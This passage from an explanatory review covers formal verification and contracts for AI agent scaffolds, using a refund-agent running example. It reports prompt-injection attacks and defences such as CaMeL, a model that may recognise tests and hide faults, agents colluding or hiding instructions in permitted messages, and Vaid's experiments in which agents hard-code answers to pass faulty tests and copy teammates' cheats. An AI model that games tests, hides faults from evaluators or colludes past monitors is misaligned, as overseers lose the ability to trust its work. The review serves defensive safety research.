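- **Eleven benchmarks are too few.** They had the coders score five more, and again none tested whether users could check the answers.
- **The list of eight aspects comes from research on human-computer interaction and was bound to find these gaps.** They accept that another list would produce a different audit. The objection does weaken the audit's main finding, because a benchmark of factual accuracy never set out to measure whether users can check an answer. It does not affect the argument about identifiability, which needs no benchmarks at all.

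Finally, they ran an experiment with three models, 15 prompts and four scaffolds, each a different version of the system prompt. Coders scored each of the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well it supported checking, without knowing which scaffold had produced it. One scaffold told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer. On the 12 prompts that left out necessary details, this scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 both with and without it. Llama-4-Scout's average fell from 1.25 to 0.50, though its differences across the four scaffolds were not statistically significant.

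If the result is right, a scaffold that works well with one model may do nothing for another, so a developer that changes its model has to test its scaffold again. But each average is based on 12 transcripts, and the result for GPT-4o is puzzling. The paper illustrates the same scaffold with a conversation in which GPT-4o states its confidence, lists its assumptions and explains how to verify the answer, and it gives that conversation a score of 2. The conversation was not part of the experiment, but it shows that GPT-4o can follow such instructions. The experiment needs to be repeated on a larger scale before anyone relies on the zero reported for GPT-4o.

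### Measuring the transfer for one agent

For a model M, a scaffold S and a property q, the transfer error is

Δ(M, S, q) = score of the agent on q − score of the model alone on q

As a general rule, scaffold-generalization is the claim that Δ is small for every combination that matters. The evidence supports a much weaker claim, that for some scaffolds Δ is close to zero on average across models and properties. This might help a regulator who wants to know whether a scaffold does harm across the market. But the shop has one model, one scaffold and one rule, and its Δ may be far from the average.

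Measuring that Δ need not take much work. The engineers can give the same claims to the bare model and to the agent, with the agent's tools connected to a test account, and compare the results. Gringras calculates that 500 items in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about six percentage points from a score of 90%.

A comparison of this size can expose a badly matched scaffold, but it provides very little evidence about rare failures. Suppose the bare model breaks the $500 rule on 0.3% of claims. An agent within Gringras's margin of two points could break it on 2.3%, almost eight times as often, or 23,000 claims in a million. For a rule like this, the engineers can't estimate the agent's failure rate by adding a small correction to the model's, so they have to test the agent itself on enough claims to bound the rate directly, or enforce the rule in code that doesn't depend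 on the model.

The test of the agent may be faulty too, for instance if it covers the agent's replies but not its tool calls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a test on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. The shop could put a model trained to overpay persistent customers in the real scaffold and run the usual tests. If the tests miss the overpayments, a clean result for the real agent means little. Catching them would show that the tests can detect at least that fault in that scaffold, though a model that recognises a test could still hide the same fault.

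## Proving the agent's software safe whatever the model outputs

If code outside the model enforces the $500 rule, the shop needs to know that the code works for every request the model could write, and no longer needs to know how often the model breaks the rule. Because the scaffold is ordinary software, a proof can cover every request, which testing can't. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives such a proof for a small agent framework.

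### A model that may request anything

Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their program calls the model through a method with a declared return type but no body. The verifier has no code to analyze, so it must allow for any value of that type at any time. This very crude over-approximation of the model is called havoc semantics.

The return type lists the actions that the software accepts. For the refund agent, these might be:

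- Pay(claim, amount)
- Escalate(claim)
- Reply(claim, text)

Pay(claim 17, $5,000) is a value of this type, so the proof has to cover it. Changing a customer's bank details is not on the list, so the model cannot request it.

An action is only a request to the software. A boundary event is what the software then does to the outside world, such as sending a command to the payment service. If the software refuses a request, the event has no external effect. Because the policy restricts events, the agent can comply with it even when the model's requests are extreme.

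### The three conditions and the proof

In each step, the software starts in a state s, receives an action a, produces an event e and moves to a state s′. It must respond to every action in every state. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy.

As in ordinary refinement, there are two machines, an abstract one M and an implementation I, each with its own policy. I refines M if someone can define which states and which events of the two machines correspond, so that:

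1. The initial states correspond.
2. Whenever the machines are in corresponding states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action that produces a corresponding event and ends in a corresponding state.
3. Whenever M's step satisfies M's policy, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy.

The second condition is forward simulation with events attached. The third is needed because the two policies may use different vocabularies, such as dollars in one and cents in the other.

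By the soundness theorem, if M satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, then I satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions. The proof starts with any run of I. Because the machines start in corresponding states, applying the second condition at each step builds a run of M with the same actions. M satisfies its policy on this run by assumption, so by the third condition each step of I satisfies I's policy.

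The proof represents the model only as a sequence of actions, so it holds whether the model chooses them at random or plans them over the whole run.

### A request for $5,000

Suppose that for each claim the scaffold stores the total paid so far and a limit, which is $500 unless a manager has approved a higher one. When the model requests a payment, the scaffold pays only if the amount plus the total paid so far is within the limit.

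| What happens | Limit | Event | Total paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model requests $300 | $500 | payment of $300 | $300 |
| The model requests $5,000 | $500 | refusal | $300 |
| The model requests $300 | $500 | refusal | $300 |
| A manager approves a total of $600 | $600 | none | $300 |
| The model requests $300 | $600 | payment of $300 | $600 |

Every payment follows a successful check, so no payment takes the total above the limit in force at that moment. This holds regardless of why the model outputs a payment request. Approvals come from the staff, and none of the model's actions can create one.

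A policy can refer to a whole step rather than just a state, which helps here. Suppose the manager withdraws the approval the next day. The records now show $600 paid against a limit of $500, so the claim "the total never exceeds the limit" is false, even though every payment was allowed when the agent made it. A policy about payment steps avoids this problem.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) verifies a similar gate for agent frameworks. Among other properties, it shows that the gate holds any effect that needs approval until approval is given, and never releases an effect twice. The main proofs concern a formal model that mirrors the program line by line, and separate tests compare this model with the program. The work exposed two defects that earlier testing had missed.

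### The PocketFlow proof and what it leaves to trust

Moon and Varshney applied their theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which an agent is a graph of nodes and each node's action determines which node runs next. They verified the loop that runs these nodes for an interface with four kinds of action. Under their policy, the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked the proof and compiled the verified program to Python. When they ran the Python version on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

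Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the graph. A model doing this work could write a specification that merely describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, and they checked that deliberately damaged versions of each proof failed.

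An experiment without the hiding exposed a gap in those checks. The property required every entry in a list of tool calls to be an approved tool. One of the agents recorded its document reads elsewhere, so the model's specification left the list empty. The property was therefore true of an empty list and useless, but it passed every check. A shop could make the same mistake by proving that every entry under "payments" is within the limit while its code records refunds under another name.

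Anyone who relies on the finished proof still has to trust:

- the policy, and the stated correspondence between the two machines;
- the code that turns the model's text into an action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler;
- the claim that every external effect passes through the verified interface.

The model, its prompts and its training are not on the list.

### Effects and properties that the proof does not cover

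Moon and Varshney call the last of those assumptions effect exclusivity. For the shop, it means that only the verified code can use the payment account and that the bank's software never pays twice on one command, since the second payment would be an effect without an event. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves a similar theorem and also has to assume that its monitor controls every effect.

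Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every possible action, but less clearly true of the effect exclusivity assumption, which depends on operating systems and other software that nobody has verified. A model that is better at finding flaws in such software is more likely to violate the assumption. The shop should therefore review its isolation measures when it upgrades the model, even though the proof stays valid. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox.

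The property must also be boundary-enforceable, meaning expressible in terms of actions, events and stored state. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that must decide before each irreversible action whether to allow it. The gate must stop every violation and never interfere with a run that complies. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only if it can determine from its stored records and the facts supplied to it when an action would cause a violation.

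The gate can enforce a spending cap because it only needs to keep running totals. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it cannot make the confirmation happen once it lets a payment through, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed. Enforcing "no email to an outsider contains personal data" requires a judgement about the text. The gate could enforce this rule if that judgement were reliable, but in practice it comes from a classifier that can make mistakes.

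For the same reason, a proof about the scaffold can't establish that the agent is truthful. The scaffold can ensure that replies go only to the customer who made the claim, but it can't tell whether "we have examined your photo carefully" is true or whether a customer deserved $400. *Kairos* (2026), which describes another monitor for agents, acknowledges that a monitor can control every effect and still release the wrong ones. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) gives examples from scientific computing, where a permitted job can compute the wrong thing and an agent can misreport a correct result.

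Permitted payments can add up to a large loss. If the shop handles a million claims a year, an agent that paid $500 on every one would give away $500 million without breaking the rule. Proving that the software enforces a cap on total payments is just as easy, though agents that share the cap would need to keep a common total. A cap of $50,000 a day would limit the loss to about $18 million a year but would also delay legitimate refunds on unusually busy days.

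### CaMeL, AgentSpec and VeriGuard

Other designs also secure the scaffold instead of the model, with different guarantees. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how one language model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values, such as an amount, from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before each tool call. A customer's letter can therefore change a value but cannot add a step to the plan.

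Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduced AgentSpec, which lets people write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can make the software ask the user to confirm a transfer if the recipient is not a family member. The rules have a precise meaning, but there is no theorem that a set of rules prevents the harm its author meant to prevent. Rules can also be too strict. One that a language model wrote to prevent accidents with liquids banned all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering a plant.

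In *VeriGuard* (2025), by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, a language model translates a safety request into a policy function and a set of formal constraints, and a verifier proves that the function meets them. When the agent runs, a language model is called again to read the agent's data and fill in the function's arguments. If it reads $5,000 as $500, the verified function will approve $500, as its constraints allow, even though the actual amount is $5,000. VeriGuard's proof therefore does not guarantee safety for every model output. In Moon and Varshney's design, by contrast, the code can check the same amount that it sends to the bank.

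Agents complete fewer tasks with each of the three designs, at least in some tests. The figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | What the software enforces | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot change the plan, and values in tool calls obey a policy | 49 of 97 in one test, 29 of 97 in another |
| AgentSpec | Written rules run at chosen moments | 58.6% of safe household tasks without it, 54.3% with it |
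| VeriGuard, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Policy code meets its constraints, given correct arguments | 99.8% with no attack and no defence, 85.1% under attack with VeriGuard |

The CaMeL figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, run without attacks. With a small Claude model, Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 tasks and that its policies blocked at least 17 of the others. *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 tasks but withstood all 629 attacks in the test. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own design on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks. Their design completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL when neither enforced its policies, and about twice as many when both did.

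*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning. Better planning would help with tasks that fail because the plan is wrong, which happened in at least 22 of the 97 cases that Nikolaou and colleagues ran. It would not help with tasks that require something the policy forbids. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) recovers some of those tasks by letting the user endorse particular data, which reduces security somewhat.

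An agent's usefulness also depends on how its software responds to a violation. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses in an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack. When the software ended the whole task at the first violation, the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending tool call raised completion to 44.6%, and also explaining the problem and asking for a new plan raised it to 63.3%. No attacks succeeded under these three responses. When the software explained the problem but did not block the call, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. A scaffold that is safe for every action can give such explanations freely, because the proof already covers the model's next request.

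Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the arbitrary-output assumption. In their design, the agent writes programs in a typed language, and the software refuses to run any program whose types break the policy. In ordinary tests, all four models resisted all 105 attacks without the policies, so the policies appeared to add nothing. The researchers then forced the parts of the agent that read an attacker's text to obey it. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs, but Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 of 735 tasks instead of 523. Testing such a safeguard only on well-behaved models can therefore hide its benefit while still showing the drop in completed tasks.

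CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before the agent acts. It can therefore reject a plan that opens a ticket and never resolves or escalates it, which a gate that checks one action at a time cannot do. For the shop, the same method could show that every path through a plan ends in a payment, a refusal or a referral to staff, provided the tools respond when the plan runs.

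### Wider actions, weaker guarantees

Moon and Varshney's guarantee is strongest when the list of actions is short and specific. If one of the actions is "run this command", the proof can establish only that the agent runs commands when it is allowed to, because the policy treats a command that sorts a spreadsheet the same as one that sends it to a stranger.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) try to recover a guarantee for agents that need such freedom. Their system runs each command in isolation, records its effects on files and the network, and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload". It makes the effects permanent only if their policy allows them. The researchers proved seven properties of the policy for runs of any length, including that data labelled secret never reaches the agent.

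These proofs assume that observed behaviour has been translated correctly into abstract actions. That translation is tested rather than proved, and the tests found gaps. An AI agent told to defeat the system succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third version.

The translation also has to err on the side of caution. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the system treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. In tests on two benchmarks, the system blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, along with 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. But Sistla and colleagues classify 28% of the runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other as impossible for any formal monitor to judge, because doing so requires understanding content. An agent might, for example, make a malicious change to a file it has permission to edit.

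If the shop wants its agent to run scripts that reconcile the accounts, it would do better to run them on a machine with no access to the payment service. The verified code could then remain the only route to the bank, and the proof of the $500 rule would not have to cover the scripts.

### Certified alignment or bounded damage?

A proof that holds for every model gives no information about any particular one, including whether it is trying to follow the shop's policy or rob the shop. Christiano defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do, so under his definition the proof is no evidence of alignment. Moon and Varshney accept this. They call the guarantee "independent of alignment" in their subtitle and compare it to the control rods that drop into a nuclear reactor when active control is lost.

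On the other hand, the shop deploys an agent, and the model is only part of it. The owner wants an agent that never pays more than $500 on a claim without approval, and this agent never does, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. No amount of testing could establish that as firmly. For a rule like this, the model's intentions matter only because they help predict whether the agent will follow it, and the proof already shows that it will.

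These positions conflict only if both sides insist on using the word "aligned". The proof certifies that the agent has one property an aligned refund agent would have. It does not cover anything the rule leaves open, such as which customers get paid, so the model's aims and judgement still matter there.

The proof does reduce how much the shop has to know about those aims. Suppose tests show that the agent wrongly pays at most 0.3% of claims, or 3,000 in a million. The limit keeps the loss on those million claims to at most $1.5 million, apart from claims where a manager approved a larger payment. Without the limit, a single payment could be any size, so the test result would put no bound on the loss.

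## Combining certified components

Suppose the shop runs two refund agents, one for email and one for chat. Each has a certificate proving that its own payments on a claim never total more than $500 without approval. A customer with a broken television writes to both. Each agent pays $400, so the customer receives $800 that nobody approved. Both certificates remain true because each covers only one agent's payments.

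The shop could lower each agent's limit to $250. Two amounts of at most $250 add up to at most $500, so the two certificates would together imply the shop's rule. But then neither agent could pay an honest $400 claim, and adding a third agent would mean cutting every limit again.

### A rule that needs two capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states the problem in a general form. A system has a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each stating that certain capabilities together produce another one. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains A and everything that can be produced from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

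Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The smallest example has capabilities u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → f. The closures are

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The rule applies only to the union, because only the union contains both u₁ and u₂. In the shop, u₁ is the email agent's ability to pay $400 on a claim, u₂ is the chat agent's ability to do the same, and f is a total payment above $500 without approval.

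If every rule has only one prerequisite, two components that are safe separately are also safe together, because anything the pair can reach, one of them can reach alone. A diagram with arrows from each tool to the tools it unlocks treats every prerequisite as sufficient by itself, so it won't show the danger that arises when a rule needs several.

In larger systems the forbidden capability may be several steps away. Suppose one agent sorts the staff's email and another submits payments, with these rules:

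1. {read staff email} → know approval codes
2. {know approval codes, submit payments} → pay any amount

| Starting capabilities | First round adds | Second round adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read staff email | Know approval codes | Nothing |
| Submit payments | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both | Know approval codes | Pay any amount |

A program can do this calculation quickly. It keeps a count of the missing prerequisites for each rule and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k prerequisites per rule, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk.

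According to Spera, a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Reading staff email and submitting payments form such a set. The shop could keep a list of these sets and check it before adding an agent. If the list is too long to compile, the engineers can calculate the closure of the combined capabilities directly, and repeat the calculation whenever a new tool adds a rule.

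This works only if someone has written down the rules, including the ones nobody intended. The model also can't represent quantities, because a capability never runs out once a system has it. The refund example fits only because it treats each agent's $400 payment as a separate capability.

Spera examined 900 recorded or annotated tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found joint prerequisites in 42.6% of the sequences. An automatic rule identified many of these prerequisites, and the planned replication on two more benchmarks had not been done. Joint prerequisites are usually harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure shows that pairwise diagrams leave out a common kind of dependency, but it does not estimate how often combinations of agents are dangerous.

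Spera concedes that the failure of safe sets to combine is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians knew it from rules of this form in the 1970s, and security engineers have long studied attackers who combine permissions. But Spera goes too far in saying that better component design cannot repair the failure, since the $250 limits repair it in the shop. The theorem shows only that the safety of each part is not enough, without further argument, to conclude that the whole is safe.

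### Contracts and circular promises

A contract can supply the further argument by stating what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example close to the shop's, in which the agent guarantees that it issues refunds only within the authorized limit and assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information. A refund request is a trigger rather than an assumption, because it is an event during the run that creates an obligation for the agent.

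Assume-guarantee reasoning combines contracts by showing that each component's guarantee meets the other's assumption. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, writes ⟨P⟩ X ⟨Q⟩ for the claim that any system containing X and satisfying P also satisfies Q. The obvious rule for two components is then

from ⟨P₂⟩ X₁ ⟨P₁⟩ and ⟨P₁⟩ X₂ ⟨P₂⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ X₁ ∥ X₂ ⟨P₁ and P₂⟩

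where X₁ ∥ X₂ is the two components running together and "true" means that they need no further assumption.

This rule is unsound. Suppose the email agent decides a claim once the chat agent has decided it, and the chat agent decides it once the email agent has. Each agent eventually decides if the other does, so both premises hold, but the two agents can wait for each other forever.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains when circular reasoning works. In its example, one process repeatedly copies d into c while another copies c into d, and both values start at 0. Each process keeps its own value at 0 forever if the other does, and both values do stay at 0. Each process also eventually sets its value to 1 if the other does, but neither value ever becomes 1. The first property is a safety property, so a violation would have to happen at some moment, and the first process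 to change its value would have done so while the other's value was still 0. The second property can be violated without any such moment, because a process can simply never set its value to 1.

The computer scientist Ken McMillan turned this idea into a sound rule, which Rushby checked by machine. Write P₂ ▷ P₁ for "if P₂ has held at every earlier step, P₁ holds now". The rule is

from ⟨H⟩ X₁ ⟨P₂ ▷ P₁⟩ and ⟨H⟩ X₂ ⟨P₁ ▷ P₂⟩, conclude ⟨H⟩ X₁ ∥ X₂ ⟨always P₁ and P₂⟩

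H is any extra property that both components may rely on. The proof is an induction over time. At the first step there are no earlier steps, so both premises apply and both properties hold. If both properties have held at every step before step t, then both hold at t by the premises.

For the refund agents, let P₁ be the premise that the email agent records each payment in a shared ledger and never pushes the actual total paid on a claim above the claim's limit. P₂ is the same premise for the chat agent. Each agent checks the ledger before it pays, so it can stay within the limit as long as the other has recorded every earlier payment. H has to be the condition that only one agent at a time can check the ledger, pay and record the payment. Without H, both agents could read a total of $0 at the same moment and each pay $400. Engineers who tried to prove P₁ and P₂ without H would discover this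 problem, because neither agent can guarantee anything about a total that the other is changing.

A rule of this kind won't prove every correct combination. Maier (2003) shows that circular rules that examine components separately cannot be both sound and complete, so engineers may sometimes have to analyse the combined system. The assumptions must also be consistent with one another. In Gopinath's example, one contract lets an operator revoke an agent's authority at any time, while another lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. No system can satisfy both, so a proof that assumes both is worthless even if someone has checked it carefully.

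Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has each learning agent meet its own obligations while relying on all the others to meet theirs, and restricts the obligations to safety properties. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents from their parts. It lists contracts for language-model agents as an open challenge because the agents' outputs vary.

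### Failures that bypass the interface

A contract covers only the interactions its writers anticipated. Aviation regulators approve whole aircraft, and Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, asks what would have to be true for engineers to certify software components separately. The main obstacle is that interfaces describe normal operation, while certification largely concerns what happens when something breaks.

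Rushby's example is the tyres of Concorde. In normal operation, the tyres carry the aircraft's weight and give off heat after they retract. A specification of the tyres would cover strength, durability and grip on a wet runway. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. An engineer who examined only the tyre could not find this danger, because it is not one of the tyre's normal interactions with the aircraft and might not exist if the tanks were elsewhere.

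A later paper, *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011), sorts such surprises into two kinds. Some arise through a pathway nobody anticipated, like the one from the tyre to the tank. Others are unexpected behaviour on a known pathway, as when an agent writes a wrong total to the ledger.

Partitioning deals with the unanticipated pathways by having the operating system and network confine each component, so that even a failed one can affect the others only by sending bad data or doing its job badly. The components cannot enforce this themselves, since a failed component may ignore any rule. A verified kernel such as seL4 could separate the shop's two agents this way.

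For the known pathways, Rushby extends contracts to cover failure. Each component has a normal guarantee at level 0 and weaker guarantees at higher levels, for use when it or its neighbours have failed. For the refund agents, the levels might be:

| Level | What the ledger does | What the two agents guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives the correct total | Together they pay no more than $500 on a claim without approval |
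| 1 | Gives no answer | They pay nothing and pass each claim to staff |
| 2 | May give a wrong total | Each still counts its own payments, so together they pay at most $1,000 |

At level 1, if each agent could pay up to $250 instead of stopping when the ledger failed, the total could reach $650. The email agent might have paid $400 before the failure, and the chat agent could then pay another $250.

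Certification must then show that each component works safely under every combination of faults it is meant to tolerate, and that it delivers one of its guarantees. It must also show that failures do not spread in what Rushby calls a domino effect. If a component's internal faults have severity i, and all its neighbours deliver guarantees of level i or better, the component must also deliver a guarantee of level i or better. Suppose that when the ledger stops responding, both agents query it so often that it cannot restart. Their queries make the original failure worse, so the shop should not certify the combination.

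Rushby also advises against letting one component control another's progress. If the chat agent waits for the email agent to acknowledge each message, the chat agent stops when the email agent fails. A protocol that makes communication more reliable in normal operation can therefore make failures spread further.

Contracts are also difficult to use in practice. If two vendors design their agents independently, each would guarantee exactly what the other assumes only by luck. Rushby writes in the slides for the 2011 talk, "Components seldom advertise their failures". Rushby suggests calculating the weakest assumptions under which a component works and showing them to whoever combines it with others.

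Rushby illustrates the method with a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. The engineer starts with no assumptions and uses an analysis tool to search for a case in which the pair delivers a wrong answer. The engineer then adds an assumption that excludes the case and runs the tool again. Four rounds produced four assumptions, including that two faulty processors never produce the same wrong answer and that any input the two processors both receive is the correct one. The tool also found a case in which two working processors received different wrong inputs that happened to give the same result. Engineers can eliminate that case by having the checker compare the inputs too.

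If a shop has two agents review each refund claim and pays only when both approve, the agents form a self-checking pair. Random hardware faults rarely affect two processors in the same way, but two copies of one language model may well misread the same photograph in the same way. If each copy wrongly approves 0.3% of claims and their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve about 9 claims in a million. If they always err together, both will wrongly approve 3,000 in a million, the same number as one agent alone.

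### Building a hierarchy from local proofs

Gopinath's main theorem gives conditions under which proofs about the components together establish a refinement of the whole system. The components form a tree. Each has a state, a condition that the state must always satisfy, a law for its steps, and a rule for which proposed steps it accepts. A parent connects its children, checks the steps they take together, and determines which steps a child may take alone. Gopinath calls the parent a clock because it counts the joint steps.

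The theorem, called "local obligations suffice", requires two things:

1. Every component at the bottom of the tree obeys its own law, keeps its own condition true, and refines its specification.
2. Every parent keeps its condition true through all joint steps and all steps that it lets a child take alone, and it refines its own specification. The engineers prove this using only the specifications of its immediate children.

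The whole tree then refines the specification at the root. The proof starts at the bottom, where the conclusion is the first requirement, and works upwards. At a parent whose children already refine their specifications, each step of the real children either matches a permitted step of the specified children or changes nothing visible to the parent. Whatever the engineers proved about the parent with specified children therefore also holds with the real ones. The argument works for any number of levels, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

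For the refund agents, the parent's condition is that combined payments on each claim stay within the approved limit. Suppose the parent lets each agent pay as long as that agent's own total on the claim is at most $500. Once the email agent has paid $400, the chat agent can pay another $400, which violates the parent's condition, so the engineers cannot complete the proof. They can complete it if the parent permits a payment only when the combined total stays within the limit. The theorem is consistent with Spera's because its "local" obligations include obligations on the parent, which concern the agents in combination.

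In another of Gopinath's examples, two agents share a budget of 10, and a supervisor will sign only for totals of up to 5. After one agent spends 2, the supervisor signs and lets the other act alone. The second agent then spends 6. The total of 8 is within the budget, so the parent allows it without asking the supervisor, whose record still shows 2. The budget guarantee holds throughout, but it would be wrong to read the supervisor's signature as approval of the current total. An organization that lets agents spend between approvals should show its managers the current total beside the amount they signed for.

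The theorem is about a mathematical model. Gopinath proposes that separate copies of Lean check each component's steps in a running system, but nobody has built this yet. Someone would also have to prove that the real messages and payments match the model, including after crashes and half-finished tool calls. The theorem also doesn't guarantee progress, since Gopinath's Lean files include a component that meets every condition and can never take a step.

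Even with such a theorem, engineers have to do some work for each new combination. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that reusing the proofs of modules saves effort, but that compatibility checks still depend on which modules are combined. Recording the assumptions also lets engineers trace, for example, which contracts relied on a payment provider's old access policy if the provider changes it.

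### Agents that copy their neighbours

Under a contract, a component's guarantee stays fixed as long as its assumptions hold. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that tested how much AI agents' behavior depends on what they see other agents do. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna.

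Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write special code to pass the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance with code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents may cheat more on some problems than others, which could explain part of that gap, so the experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause. In one of these, adding one accepted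 cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The record includes the method of cheating as well as the reviewer's verdict.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% were cheating after the same number of rounds.

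These results don't show that every group of agents will behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

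Still, the weights and the rule against cheating were the same whether agents worked alone or saw a cheat. A contract that promised "cheats on at most 7% of tasks", based on tests of single agents, would have been false in most of the teams where a cheat had been accepted. The contract could assume that no teammate has cheated, but then each agent's honesty depends on the others', and McMillan's induction works only if nobody ever makes the first violation. If each of 16 agents cheats independently 4% of the time when the record is clean, the chance that none of them cheats in a round is about 52%. Once one does, the assumption is false for everyone who reads the record.

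A contract about the agents' software still holds when agents copy one another, because a proof that covers every output of the model also covers the copied ones. The email agent may learn from the chat agent's log that nobody checks photographs, but it still cannot bypass the ledger to make a payment. For conduct that code cannot check, the shop would have to test the agents together and show them realistic records of one another's work, including some bad work that an earlier check had accepted.

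### Separating capabilities on purpose

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that combining agents can also improve safety when several limited agents replace one broad agent. Like Spera, they start from the premise that much harm requires several capabilities at once. If no single agent has all of them, agents must interact to cause the harm, and software can log, check or block what passes between them.

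Hyland and colleagues' main example is an assistant that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages to outsiders. A prompt injection on a web page could make this assistant leak the private data. They would split the abilities among three agents. One summarises private data under strict rules, a second reads web pages in isolation, and a third sends only approved messages. A verifier checks what passes between them.

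In Spera's terms, dividing capabilities among agents does not change their union, so if the agents can pass anything to one another, the closure is the same as for a single agent. Division helps only if the interfaces prevent some combinations. Hyland and colleagues largely accept this. They say that local contracts do not in general ensure the safety of the whole system, and that their proposal is only a rule of thumb until someone proves theorems about when local contracts do ensure it. They also warn that agents may collude, reassemble a dangerous combination through delegation, or hide forbidden information in a permitted message. For example, a planning agent could hide instructions in a search query.

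Vaid's experiments add a reason for caution, since any message one agent sends another could influence it. Hyland and colleagues recommend using different models, data and tools for agents that check one another, so that they don't share blind spots. They report no experiments, and list comparisons between divided and single systems as future work.

The case for dividing a system is much stronger when one of the parts is simple enough to verify. The shop could stop both refund agents from paying customers directly and have them send requests to a small payment program that keeps one total per claim. The agents would still read letters and judge photographs, but even if both made the same mistake, the program would reject a second $400 request on the same television, just as it would reject a single request for $800. The engineers would only need to prove that this program enforces the $500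 rule, and the proof would remain valid if the shop added a third agent, as long as that agent had no other way to make payments.

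## Certifying the deployed system with its people and procedures

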